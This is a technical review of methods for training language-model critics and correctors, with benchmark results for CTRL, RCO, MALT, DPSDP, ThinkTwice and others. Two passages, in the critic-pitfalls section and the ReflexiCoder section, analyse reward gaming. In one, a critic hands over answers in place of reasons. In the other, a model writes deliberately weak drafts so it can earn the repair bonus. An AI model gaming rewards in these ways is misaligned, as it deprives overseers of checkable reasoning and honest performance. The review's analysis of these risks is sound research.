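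GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly on its first try. With comments from a critic that had only been fine-tuned, it sorted 38.9% correctly, probably because the critic's training examples described errors that a program had inserted, not the ones GPT-3 makes. Training the critic with reinforcement learning raised the figure to 66.1%, but telling GPT-3 to improve its answer, with no critic, gave 65.9%. Accurate critiques gave 75.9%, so GPT-3 could use good comments. The critic helped more with planning, where word overlap with the reference plans was 15.8 with the instruction alone, 22.1 with the trained critic and 40.7 with human comments.

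### CTRL

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTRL, a method that uses GRPO to train a critic for programming. The critic started as Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, and the same model, kept fixed, was the generator. The training set had 18,820 problems with tests.

Training had two stages. In the first, the critic wrote critiques with the test results in its prompt, and the team fine-tuned it to write the same critiques without seeing the results. In the second, the critic wrote several critiques of one draft, and the generator revised the draft once for each. A critique earned a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The team had also tried PPO, but its value network predicted the value of critiques poorly and training was unstable.

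Every comment in a group is about the same draft, so the critic gets no credit for a draft that was already right. Rewarding improvement instead of success would produce the same advantages, as with a separate corrector.

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, after one revision. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Source of comments | Programs that pass | Went from wrong to right | Went from right to wrong |
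|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Critic after the first stage | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| CTRL | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o's comments led to slightly more repairs than CTRL's, so CTRL's lead comes entirely from breaking fewer correct programs. The share of correct programs that became wrong fell from 38% after the first training stage to 11% after reinforcement learning. Each comment ends with a verdict on whether the draft is correct. These verdicts were about equally accurate overall before and after reinforcement learning, so the improvement probably came from the advice itself.

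Xie and colleagues then attached the critics to GPT-4o, a stronger generator that had played no part in training.

| Critic for GPT-4o | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 32.3% | 77.7% | 43.5% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.2% | 35.4% | 76.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% | 34.8% | 77.4% | 44.4% |
| CTRL | 23.0% | 33.4% | 77.8% | 44.8% |

CTRL helped GPT-4o on CodeContests, where five rounds raised the score to 25.5%. On LiveCodeBench, the untrained critic scored two points higher than the trained one. A weaker critic can therefore help a stronger generator, but in this experiment training the critic showed a clear benefit on only one of three benchmarks.

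The reward also doesn't depend on how fast a program runs, as long as it finishes in time. When Qwen2.5-Coder wrote programs for LiveCodeBench, 10.5% of its first drafts ran out of time, compared with 16.6% of its programs after CTRL's comments.

### Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization

CTRL judges a comment by a single revision, which is a noisy test. Suppose one comment leads to a correct revision 60% of the time and another does so 40% of the time. With one revision each, the better comment scores higher 36% of the time, the worse one 16%, and they tie otherwise. With five revisions each, the better comment scores higher 63% of the time and the worse one 17%.

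Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, do use five revisions. Their method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), covers dialogue, summaries, question answering, maths and code. Because some of these tasks have no answer key, a judge model compares each revision with the draft. The comment's reward, called its critique utility, is

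CU(c) = average over revisions of (1 if better than the draft, 0.5 if equal, 0 if worse)

The judge compares each pair twice with the order swapped, so the reward averages ten judgements. For each draft, the critic writes four comments, and training minimises

( log[pθ(c)/p(c)] + log Z − CU(c)/β )²

averaged over them. Here p is the critic before training, and Z is the average of exp(CU/β) over the four comments. Minimising this makes a comment more likely if its utility is high relative to the others. Unlike DPO, it uses the size of each reward and not just which comment was better.

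The team trained five critics with 7 to 13 billion parameters on drafts from four Llama models. For comparison, they trained critics with DPO on pairs of comments, where the judge chose the better comment without seeing any revision. The table shows accuracy for the critic based on Llama-3-8B when five Llama models wrote and revised the drafts.

| Revision | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
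| None | 42.1% | 17.1% | 35.8% |
| Without comments | 54.4% | 22.9% | 37.2% |
| Untrained critic | 58.1% | 25.4% | 39.3% |
| Critic trained on preferred comments | 60.8% | 21.9% | 39.0% |
| RCO | 71.0% | 32.3% | 41.1% |
| Untrained Llama-3-70B as critic | 76.1% | 36.9% | 41.6% |

Training a critic on comments chosen because they looked better helped little, and it hurt results on MATH. Human readers' preference for a critic's comments was also a poor guide to their preference for the resulting revisions. They preferred RCO's comments to Llama-3-70B's by 50.5 percentage points, but preferred the resulting revisions by only 19.5 points. When they compared RCO with the critic trained on better-looking comments, they preferred RCO's comments by 8.5 points and its revisions by 20.5 points.

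Llama-3-70B was the strongest generator tested, and RCO had not used its drafts in training. GPT-4 as judge gave its revisions an average utility of 87.5% when it revised without comments. This fell to 79.4% with comments from the untrained 8-billion-parameter critic and was 89.1% with RCO's comments, so most of RCO's benefit for this generator came from undoing the harm of an untrained critic. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter critics did better, at 92.1% and 93.6%.

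### What comments add and what can go wrong

A critic's main attraction is that it gives reasons. A person can read "6 must be subtracted from 53, so check the last sum" and judge whether it is true, whereas a corrector may return 47 without explanation. A critic also leaves the final writing to the generator, which may be the more capable model.

Training a critic can also be as effective as training the generator. *Critique-RL* (2025) compares a fixed generator paired with a trained critic with a generator trained directly with reinforcement learning on the same reasoning traces. One answer revised with the critic's help was more accurate than a majority vote over twelve answers from the trained generator. However, Aggarwal and colleagues found that, for combining drafts, training the generator gave most of the gain on one benchmark. A developer who can train either model should therefore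 test both.

A critic can earn the reward by stating an answer instead of critiquing the response. "The answer is 47" earns as much as an explanation of the faulty sum, and may earn more because the generator can copy an answer more easily than it can act on advice. A critic that learns this becomes a corrector, and the generator just copies its answers. Accuracy may not fall, but the comment no longer gives a person any reasons to check. A strong generator may also accept a weak critic's wrong answer.

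Some of RCO's gains may come from critic comments that contain the answer, since three of the five generators were older Llama-2 models that a Llama-3 critic could probably outperform on maths. A developer could test this by removing final answers from the comments and measuring how much accuracy falls.

A useful comment can also fail because the reviser ignores it or can't act on it. If the critic correctly questions the sum 33 + 20 − 6 = 49 and the reviser repeats 49, the comment gets a reward of 0. If the critic instead wrongly claims that 34 numbers are divisible by 3, and the reviser ignores this and redoes the sum correctly, the false comment gets 1. Averaging over several revisions reduces the effect of luck, but if the reviser ignores every comment, all comments have the same expected reward and the critic learns nothing.

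Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested how much the reviser matters in writing tasks. With the draft and reviser fixed, a larger critic wrote comments that a judge model rated more highly, but on average the reviser did not follow them much more closely or improve the text much more. A larger reviser, given the same draft and comment, followed the comment more closely and improved the text more. Their remedy is a judge that reads the draft, comment and revision together and scores whether the comment identifies a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it, and whether that part of the text improved.

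Another remedy is to give the critic a second reward that does not depend on the reviser. *ProCrit* (2026), a method for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, has the critic score each draft as well as comment on it, and rewards the critic for scoring correct drafts high and incorrect ones low. The other reward depends on how a frozen model revises the draft after reading the comment, and is neutral if the comment brings no observable improvement. Under GRPO, however, a neutral reward still discourages a comment when others in the group earn more.

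### MALT

If the generator and the corrector are trained along with the critic, credit for the result has to be divided among the three models. The simplest rule gives all three the final reward. This would reward the critic for a useless comment when the draft was already right and the corrector copied the draft, and it would penalise the generator for a good draft that a later model spoiled.

*MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator, a critic (which the paper calls a verifier) and a corrector, all starting as copies of one model. It divides credit among them by trying many continuations of each output.

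1. The generator writes n drafts for each question.
2. The critic writes n critiques of each draft.
3. The corrector writes n corrections for each critique, which makes n³ corrections per question.
4. The answer key gives each correction a value of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
5. The value of a critique is the average value of its corrections, and the value of a draft is the average value of its critiques.
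6. A draft or critique counts as good if its value is above 0.5 and bad otherwise.
7. Supervised fine-tuning teaches each model to imitate its own good outputs.
8. DPO then trains the critic and the corrector on pairs of one good and one bad output for the same input.

With n = 3, each question needs 3 drafts, 9 critiques and 27 corrections, or 39 outputs in all. The method samples the whole tree only once, before training starts, so the values describe the original models.

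### A worked tree

Suppose the generator writes three drafts for the earlier question of how many numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The drafts end in 49, 53 and the correct answer, 47. Each draft receives three critiques, and each critique leads to three corrections.

| Draft | Right corrections for each critique | Value of draft | Label | Critic pairs | Corrector pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
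| 49 (wrong) | 3/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | Good | 2 | 4 |
| 53 (wrong) | 1/3, 0/3, 0/3 | 1/9 | Bad | 0 | 2 |
| 47 (right) | 2/3, 1/3, 0/3 | 1/3 | Bad | 2 | 4 |

The first draft has a value of (1 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 2/3. Its answer is wrong, but MALT labels the draft good because the critic and corrector usually fix the error. This label makes sense if only the final answer matters, since the draft with the wrong sum is a better starting point than the one that omits the overlap.

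The label becomes a problem in step 7, where the generator imitates its good drafts. In this example, it would learn to write the incorrect sum 33 + 20 − 6 = 49. This could help as long as the later models catch the error, but it makes the generator worse on its own. RRV and colleagues found that imitating failed solutions lowered accuracy, which is a reason for caution.

The third draft is right but gets a low value because poor critiques later led the corrector to change it. If the generator were trained with DPO, the training pairs in this example would rank 49 above 47.

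Both cases should be uncommon when the critic and corrector are competent, but Motwani and colleagues do not report how many wrong drafts they labelled good. A developer can avoid the problem by training the generator to imitate only correct drafts that were labelled good.

The corrector gets DPO pairs only from critiques that led to both right and wrong corrections. The second critique of the draft ending in 49 led to two right corrections and one wrong one, which make two pairs. When all three corrections are wrong, as they were for two critiques of the draft ending in 53, there is no right correction to pair or imitate, so the corrector learns nothing, as with an all-wrong group in GRPO. When all three are right, there are no pairs either, but the corrector can still imitate the corrections.

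A critique that leads to no right corrections can still provide training data for the critic. The third critique of the draft ending in 47 is one example, and it is paired as the worse critique with the first, whose value was 2/3. The draft ending in 53 gives no critic pairs because all three of its critiques fall below the fixed threshold of 0.5, even though one was clearly more useful than the other two. GRPO would have compared the three values with each other and favoured the best critique.

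Labels based on three corrections are also unreliable. A critique with a true success rate of 40% gets at least two right corrections, and so a good label, 35% of the time. Motwani and colleagues give a bound on the error in a draft's value, which rests on n² corrections:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2n²ε²)

For n = 3 and an error of 0.25, the bound is 65%, which guarantees very little. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the nine corrections are independent, when each set of three shares a critique. Motwani and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5 as a compromise, since a higher one would give cleaner labels but fewer examples.

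### MALT's results and ablations

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with n = 3 on GSM8K, MATH and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They produced 2,000 to 6,000 pairs per model and benchmark, or less than one per training question on average. Each question could have given up to 18 corrector pairs, so the small number produced suggests that the critiques probably rarely had mixed results.

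In the table, "pipeline" means a draft, a critique and a correction, and "vote" means a majority vote over three attempts.

| System | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one answer | 84.25% | 74.50% | 49.50% |
| Untrained, vote | 86.75% | 75.75% | 52.50% |
| Untrained pipeline | 84.75% | 77.50% | 51.75% |
| Untrained pipeline, vote | 87.00% | 79.00% | 53.50% |
| Fine-tuned pipeline, vote | 86.75% | 76.00% | 53.75% |
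| MALT | 83.50% | 77.50% | 52.25% |
| MALT, vote | 90.50% | 81.50% | 57.25% |

Motwani and colleagues report that MALT raises accuracy on MATH from 49.50% to 57.25%, a relative improvement of 15.66%. But this compares nine model outputs with one. Against the untrained pipeline with the same voting, MALT gains 3.75 points on MATH, 3.5 on GSM8K and 2.5 on CommonsenseQA. Without voting, MALT was no better than the untrained pipeline on average. Motwani and colleagues say that the trained models solve new problems but occasionally hallucinate, and that voting removes these errors.

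Each score is the average of four runs on random samples of test questions. The scores are all multiples of 0.25, which suggests about 100 questions per run. The standard deviations between runs are mostly between 1.5 and 4 points, so differences of two or three points are uncertain.

MALT's results are stronger on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a smaller model that had not been trained to follow instructions. On GSM8K, MALT raised the pipeline's accuracy from 60.5% to 71.0% without voting and from 62.25% to 74.5% with voting. DPO helped this model's generator but lowered the Llama generator's accuracy on MATH from 52.25% to 51.25%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that this drop occurred because Llama's developers had already trained it extensively on preferences.

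They also replaced one trained model at a time with its untrained version, and removed whole stages. Every system in this table used voting.

| System | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three trained | 90.50% | 81.50% | 57.25% |
| Untrained generator | 87.00% | 78.75% | 54.25% |
| Untrained critic | 85.75% | 76.75% | 54.50% |
| Untrained corrector | 86.25% | 75.50% | 55.25% |
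| Generator only | 84.75% | 78.75% | 54.00% |
| Generator and critic | 88.75% | 78.00% | 55.75% |
| Generator and corrector | 84.75% | 76.25% | 54.75% |

Each trained model contributed to the pipeline's performance. The models may also have come to depend on each other, since pipelines with one untrained model did no better than the fully untrained pipeline on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA.

MALT's critic is partly a corrector, so its results are weak evidence for the value of criticism alone. On GSM8K, adding the critic raised accuracy by 4 points, and adding the corrector after it raised accuracy by only 1.75 more. A critic that only commented could not raise accuracy without a corrector, but MALT's critic also supplies answers in the published examples. In one, the draft answer is that Billy can give each sibling three sodas, and the trained critic identifies the mistake in the number of siblings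 and then gives the answer as two. In another, its critique ends with the correct multiple-choice option.

### DPSDP

Yuan and Xie (2025) divide credit differently in *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*. Their method, DPSDP (Direct Policy Search by Dynamic Programming), trains one model to write both drafts and corrections and another to write critiques. It treats each output as a step in a sequence and gives a reward of 1 for every correct answer, including a correct draft.

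In its ideal form, the method works backwards. It first trains the last correction, then the critique before it, then the draft, so that each step learns to suit the trained steps that follow. At each step it maximises

E[ Q(s, a) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where s is the text so far, a is the next output, and Q(s, a) is the expected total of later rewards if the model writes a. As in DPO, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model.

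Yuan and Xie prove that the trained models come close to the best possible policy:

J(best) − J(trained) = O( H · √(C_S · C_A · ε) )

J is the expected number of right answers in a trajectory, and H is the number of outputs. The guarantee needs two assumptions.

The first is coverage, measured by two ratios that must both be finite. C_S is the largest ratio between how often the best policy reaches some text and how often the starting models do. C_A is the largest ratio between the probability that any policy under consideration gives an output and the starting model's probability of giving it. If the starting critic writes a vital comment once in 10,000 tries and the best critic writes it half the time, the ratio is at least 5,000. If the starting critic never writes it, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee does not apply.

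The second assumption is that the models learn accurately from the training samples. The mean squared error in the learned differences between the values of two outputs, measured on text from the starting models, is at most ε. More data reduces ε, but C_S and C_A can be enormous for long outputs, so the theorem is more useful for understanding what the method needs than for predicting accuracy.

In practice, Yuan and Xie depart from the theory. They train on only one round, in one step instead of working backwards. They estimate a critique's value from corrections by the starting model, because the trained corrector does not exist yet. They also turn the values into plain DPO pairs and use a larger β than the theorem suggests.

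A draft's value depends only on whether its own answer is right. One reason Yuan and Xie give is that few answers changed between right and wrong in later rounds. The table compares the rules, including the STaR-DPO baseline, which evaluates whole trajectories.

| Method | Credit for the draft | Credit for the critique | Credit for the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-DPO | Final answer | Final answer | Final answer |
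| MALT | Average success of all later corrections | Average success of its corrections | Its own answer |
| DPSDP | Its own answer | Average success of its corrections | Its own answer |

DPSDP would label the draft ending in 49 wrong and the one ending in 47 right, regardless of what the later models did with them. It therefore never trains the generator to imitate a wrong answer, but it also can't teach it that 49 is a better wrong answer than 53. *ReCrit* (2026) also treats the two answers separately. It rewards the change in correctness between a model's first and second answers, but mainly updates the second.

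DPSDP also needs fewer samples than a full tree because it explores critiques of only one draft. It generates one complete trajectory, then returns to each step and samples eight alternatives there. With one correction to test each critique, this takes about 35 outputs per question, while MALT with eight branches would take 584.

Before applying DPSDP, Yuan and Xie fine-tuned the models on critiques and corrections from a more capable model, because the untrained models were bad at critiquing and correcting. The table shows results for models with 8 billion parameters. The five successive answers are a draft and four corrections.

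| Model and benchmark | First answer | Vote over five successive answers | Vote over five independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, MATH 500 | 58.2% | 63.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1, MATH 500 | 55.8% | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| Ministral, GSM8K | 87.8% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama-3.1, GSM8K | 87.5% | 88.4% | 88.2% |

Correction clearly beat independent answers on the harder benchmark, but only barely on GSM8K. The comparison favours correction because its five successive answers also require four critiques, making nine outputs in all. The scoring may favour it too, because Yuan and Xie generally count a question as right only if at least three of the five answers are right. In an ordinary vote, two right answers can win if the wrong ones all differ, and wrong answers are more likely to differ when they are independent.

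Yuan and Xie also found that dividing the credit helped on MATH 500. For Ministral, voting over successive answers scored 58.8% with STaR-DPO and 63.2% with DPSDP. For Llama, the scores were 55.6% and 58.4%. On GSM8K, STaR-DPO was slightly better for Ministral and DPSDP for Llama. The two methods also sample differently, which explains part of the gap on MATH 500. When DPSDP sampled whole trajectories instead of returning to each step, Ministral's score there fell to 61.6%.

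Yuan and Xie's written critiques did slightly better than simple verdicts on MATH 500 and slightly worse on GSM8K. To get the verdicts, they trained another critic that said only whether the draft seemed right, together with a model to use its output. With Ministral, this pair scored 62.0% on MATH 500, 1.2 points below the system with written critiques, and 90.4% on GSM8K, 1.3 points above it. With Llama, the pair scored 2.2 points lower than the written-critique system on MATH 500 and 1.4 points higher on GSM8K. Yuan and Xie suspect that the critic that writes comments overanalyses easy problems. A developer who doesn't need readable reasons may do better with simple verdicts on such problems.

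Using separate models did not always improve accuracy. When Yuan and Xie trained a single Ministral model to write drafts, critiques and corrections, it scored 59.6% on MATH 500, 3.6 points below the two-model system, but 90.4% on GSM8K, 1.3 points above it. They suggest that learning to criticise may help a model avoid mistakes in its first answer.

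## Using one model to draft and correct

As Yuan and Xie's mixed results with a single model suggest, a second set of weights does not always help. One model can write a draft, read it and write the correction, as in SCoRe and CIPO. Training can then maximise

E[ r(y₀) ] + E[ r(y) ], with y₀ ~ πθ( · | x) and y ~ πθ( · | x, y₀)

A single model, πθ, writes both the draft and the correction, so an update that changes how it corrects also changes the drafts it corrects next. As the drafts improve, the model has fewer wrong ones to learn to correct. When draft accuracy on the training questions rises from 60% to 90%, the number of wrong drafts per hundred falls from 40 to 10.

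Training a model to both answer and correct may make its first answers better or worse, depending on the mix of answers and corrections in the training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on three sets of 20,000 examples covering the same questions. One set contained only answers, one contained only corrections, and one contained an equal mix of both. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024.

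| Training examples | First answer | Correction of four drafts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| Answers only | 38.3% | 44.3% |
| Corrections only | 26.4% | 45.0% |
| Half of each | 37.5% | 51.5% |

Training only on corrections doubled first-answer accuracy but left it 12 points lower than training on answers did. Mixing the two kinds of training lowered first-answer accuracy by less than one point and added seven points after correction.

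These models learned by imitation, but reinforcement learning provides similar evidence. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with GRPO and rewarded only for solving problems became worse at revising answers in some subjects, including law. A model trained to both solve and revise passed 28.4% of a set of revision tasks, compared with 24.3% for the GRPO model. Its training also used written feedback, which may explain part of the difference.

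A single model may also miss its own mistakes. If it doesn't know that multiples of 15 belong to both counts in the earlier example, it will miss the overlap in both the draft and the review. A separate corrector built from the same starting model would have the same gap. But models also miss errors that they know how to fix. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often correct an error that comes from someone else but leave the identical error in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average blind-spot rate of 64.5% for 14 open models, where 0% would mean that they treated both kinds of error alike. Adding the word "Wait" cut the rate by 89%. An instruction to review the draft may have a similar effect, and a developer could also try presenting the draft as another model's work.

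### ThinkTwice

ThinkTwice is perhaps the simplest way to train both jobs with GRPO. It alternates between them:

1. The model writes eight answers to each of 32 questions. The answer key marks them, and GRPO updates the model.
2. For each question, the software picks one of the eight answers at random to be the draft.
3. The updated model receives the question, the draft and a fixed instruction to check every step, fix any mistakes and otherwise explain the solution more clearly. It writes eight corrections.
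4. The answer key marks the corrections in the same way, and GRPO updates the model again.

The prompt never indicates whether the draft is correct. Each draft receives only the reward for its own answer, so the model has no incentive to write weak drafts.

*Reflect-R1* (2026), a method for answering questions about long videos, offers weak evidence for comparing drafts and corrections separately. When its developers pooled the stages to compute advantages, reflection lowered accuracy, but only from 62.1% to 61.4%.

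*ThinkTwice* trained Qwen3-4B on 7,500 maths problems and tested it on 1,526 others from five benchmarks. The scores are pass@4, the estimated chance that at least one of four attempts is right, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Training | Before correction | After correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.01% | 64.10% | 8.09 |
| GRPO | 62.22% | 67.42% | 5.20 |
| Dr. GRPO | 62.84% | 68.14% | 5.30 |
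| DAPO | 64.53% | 69.01% | 4.48 |
| ThinkTwice | 65.57% | 71.88% | 6.31 |

ThinkTwice scored highest after correction, but the untrained model gained the most from it, probably in part because it made the most mistakes. Three quarters of ThinkTwice's final lead over GRPO was already there in the first answers. Correction mattered more against DAPO, widening ThinkTwice's lead from 1.0 to 2.9 points. About half of the final lead over GRPO came from the 90 AIME problems, where ThinkTwice scored 60.4% after correction and GRPO 48.9%. With OLMo3-7B, ThinkTwice again scored highest after correction and also gained the most from it, 5.1 points compared with 4.7 for the untrained model.

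The difference between the before and after scores doesn't measure correction alone. The model sampled its drafts at a temperature of 0.7 but wrote its corrections by always choosing the most probable token. Four corrected attempts also take eight outputs instead of four. Comparing methods within a column is still fair.

Some of the gain may come from having more room to write. Each response could contain at most 3,000 tokens, and some drafts ended without an answer. In one example, the draft had the right plan for finding the area of an octagon but never completed the calculation, and the correction completed it. A longer limit might have let the draft do the same. Comparing corrected answers with first answers that had a 6,000-token limit would show how much of the gain remains.

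ThinkTwice's lead over GRPO does not come from extra sampling in training. Each phase counts as one training step, so both methods sample about the same number of responses in the same number of steps. ThinkTwice took 3% longer over 300 steps because its correction prompts include a draft, but it reached its best version in 7.2 hours, compared with 8.6 for GRPO.

### From repairing errors to preserving right answers

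During training, ThinkTwice's wrong-to-right rate stayed above the GRPO model's and peaked about halfway through. ThinkTwice's right-to-wrong rate fell almost to zero in the second half. The GRPO model's right-to-wrong rate was consistently more than five times that of ThinkTwice's best version.

Choosing drafts at random shifts training from repairing wrong answers towards leaving correct ones alone, without a schedule, because many drafts are wrong early on and most are right later. CIPO controls the same balance with an explicit rule.

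One problem in *ThinkTwice* shows both stages. The task is to find a formula for a long product that depends on a number n. At step 100, the draft calculated the first three cases and gave the value for n = 3, which is 85, as its answer. The correction kept the draft's factorisation, cancelled neighbouring terms, and reached the right formula, 8n² + 4n + 1. By step 240, the draft was right but took 1,222 words, and the correction gave the same argument in 358.

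The model probably also learns less from the correction phase as training goes on. If it makes a correct draft wrong 1% of the time, all eight corrections will be correct in 92% of groups that start from correct drafts, and those groups give no training signal. To keep improving how well the model fixes errors, a developer could then choose more wrong drafts or move to harder questions.

### Correcting other models' drafts

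A model that writes better drafts has an advantage in any test of its corrected answers. *ThinkTwice* removes this advantage with a cross-model test, in which one model writes a single draft for each problem and another writes four corrections of it. The paper tests every combination of generator and corrector, including each model with itself, so that all the correctors work on the same drafts.

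ThinkTwice was the best corrector regardless of which model wrote the draft, and it corrected the GRPO model's drafts better than the GRPO model itself did. A jointly trained model can therefore also serve as a separate corrector, and a model has little advantage in correcting its own drafts.

This is the cleanest way to compare shared and separate correctors, because any difference in the scores must come from the correction. But the test did not include a model trained only to correct, which is the most important comparison for choosing between them. Models from the same family share a starting point and training questions, so their mistakes are probably alike. The scores are again pass@4, which gives full credit even if only one of the four corrections is right.

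### iGRPO

*iGRPO* (Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye et al., 2026) uses drafts only during training. The model writes several drafts for each question, and the draft that scores best against the answer key is added to the question. The model then writes a new group of answers from this combined prompt, and only these answers are used to update it. After training, the model answers once, from the question alone.

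In the main comparison, every method generated eight responses per question. GRPO trained on all eight, while iGRPO used four as drafts and trained on the other four. The table shows average first-answer accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO | iGRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 41.08% | 45.04% | 3.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.29% | 69.87% | 1.58 |
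| OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | 75.02% | 76.07% | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.29% | 73.02% | 1.73 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-14B | 76.73% | 78.00% | 1.27 |

iGRPO did better every time, although it trained on half as many responses. The gains for the stronger models are small, and more than half of the gain for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model comes from a single benchmark, AMC. Adding the same drafting stage to DAPO and to GSPO, another variant of GRPO, raised their averages by 1.2 and 1.1 points.

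It is less clear why the method works. Hatamizadeh and colleagues suggest that the model learns to improve on its best attempt, including near misses. But if a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p, the best of N drafts is right with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

With four drafts, the chance that at least one is right is 59% when p is 20% and 94% when p is 50%. So on many questions the chosen draft is already right, and the model only has to reproduce its answer. When all four drafts are wrong, they all score 0, so scoring them against the answer key doesn't identify the one closest to correct. The formula shows that the chosen drafts get better as the model does, but it doesn't show that the model learns to correct them.

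A graded score can identify near misses. When GPT-5 replaced the answer key and scored each solution from 0 to 1, the average for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 69.87% to 70.81%. This gain fits the explanation, though GPT-5's scores may have helped in other ways.

Bi and colleagues gradually remove drafts from their prompts, whereas iGRPO includes one in every training prompt. Even so, what the model learns with iGRPO carries over to questions without a draft. The tests did not include correcting drafts, so they don't show that iGRPO makes a model better at it.

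### Code and its tests

Programming contests usually publish a few tests with each problem and keep the rest private. A deployed system can run the public tests on its draft, but a program that passes them may still be wrong.

*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a correction loop to address this problem. If a program fails a public test, the next prompt contains the program, the test and the incorrect output. If the program passes every public test, the loop still prompts the model to look for hidden faults. After four failures in a row, the model starts over. The loop stops after eight passes in a row or 16 attempts in total, and submits the last attempt.

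The training data mixed ordinary problems with prompts containing the starting model's programs, stored before training. The reward was the square of the share of tests passed before the first failure, so a program that passed nine of ten tests before failing earned 0.81 and one that passed five earned 0.25. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-2507 on LiveCodeBench v6, which has 175 problems.

| Training prompts | Reward | First answer | After the loop | Difference |
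|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.21% | 62.07% | 6.86 |
| Problems | Squared | 57.96% | 63.79% | 5.83 |
| Problems and drafts | Pass or fail | 55.36% | 61.43% | 6.07 |
| Problems and drafts | Squared | 61.57% | 67.82% | 6.25 |

The loop added about six points to every model, whether or not training had included drafts. As with ThinkTwice, training on correction helped mainly by improving first answers. The reward mattered as much as the drafts. With a pass-or-fail reward, the trained model was no better than the untrained one. Training with drafts also used nearly twice as many prompts as training on problems alone, which may explain some of its lead.

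About half of the loop's benefit for the fully trained model came from retrying. Sampling new programs until one passed the public tests, with the same limit of 16 attempts, scored 64.71%. The full loop scored 3.1 points higher. A round of the loop made a correct program incorrect only 0.5% of the time.

*ReflexiCoder* uses tests only in training. Its model writes a program, a review and a revised program in one response, without running any code. The table compares this approach with a single answer from the same model.

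| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, untrained | ReflexiCoder, one answer | ReflexiCoder, with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.02% | 94.51% | 95.73% |
| BigCodeBench | 32.63% | 35.00% | 36.84% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.75% | 52.21% | 54.12% |
| CodeForces | 23.70% | 37.34% | 37.68% |

Here too, most of the improvement is in the single answers, and the review adds less than two points. Responses with the review were also shorter, averaging 2,215 tokens per HumanEval problem compared with 3,455 without it, because the model reasoned more briefly before its first program. To get single answers, the team removed the prompt used in training, which may have made those answers longer and less accurate.

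The model reviewed its program exactly once for each of the 164 HumanEval problems and for 1,139 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench problems. The reward encourages this because it divides the bonus for a correct final program by the number of reviews. The model seems to have learned a fixed routine rather than how to judge whether a program needs another review.

The reward could also encourage weak drafts. With the published weights, turning a completely failing program into a correct one earns roughly one point more than keeping a correct one, so a model that can reliably repair its mistakes gets more reward by making them deliberately. The single-answer scores cannot rule this out because they come from a different prompt, but checking the first programs inside the reviewed responses would show whether it happens.

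### Shared or separate weights

The closest comparisons of shared and separate weights involve a critic. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained a generator that writes and revises answers and an evaluator that decides whether to send them back. The two roles either shared one LoRA adapter (a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model) or had one each.

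Separate adapters usually learned faster and reached higher accuracy. On maths, at all three model sizes, the loop with separate adapters did better than a model trained to answer alone and then placed in both roles. With Qwen3-1.7B it reached 57.6%, compared with 49.9% for one answer from the model trained alone. On code, the largest model did slightly worse in the loop than alone.

The shared adapter did worse partly because training averaged the loss over the tokens in each output, so a short verdict counted as much as a long solution. The evaluator therefore had a large influence on the shared weights, and the generator learned slowly. In a related voting system, adjusting for length removed most of the gap. Drafts and corrections are closer in length, so this problem should affect them less.

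The loop mostly improved answers that had reached the 5,120-token limit, and at the two larger sizes, allowing a single longer answer removed most of the loop's advantage. Zeng and colleagues trained each system only once and did not match computation across systems, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Separate models also did better in other studies. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), a similar loop with a solver and a verifier averaged 59.0% on maths with a shared model and 61.1% with separate ones, which together have twice as many weights. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained one role to search for information and another to answer. A shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but separate adapters overtook it.

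None of these experiments compares a model that both drafts and corrects with a separate corrector trained on the same data and with the same computation. The separate model in each experiment is a critic or a searcher rather than a corrector. A direct test would train one model with ThinkTwice, and a separate generator and corrector with the same total number of responses. The ThinkTwice model and the separate corrector would then correct the same drafts, as in the cross-model test.

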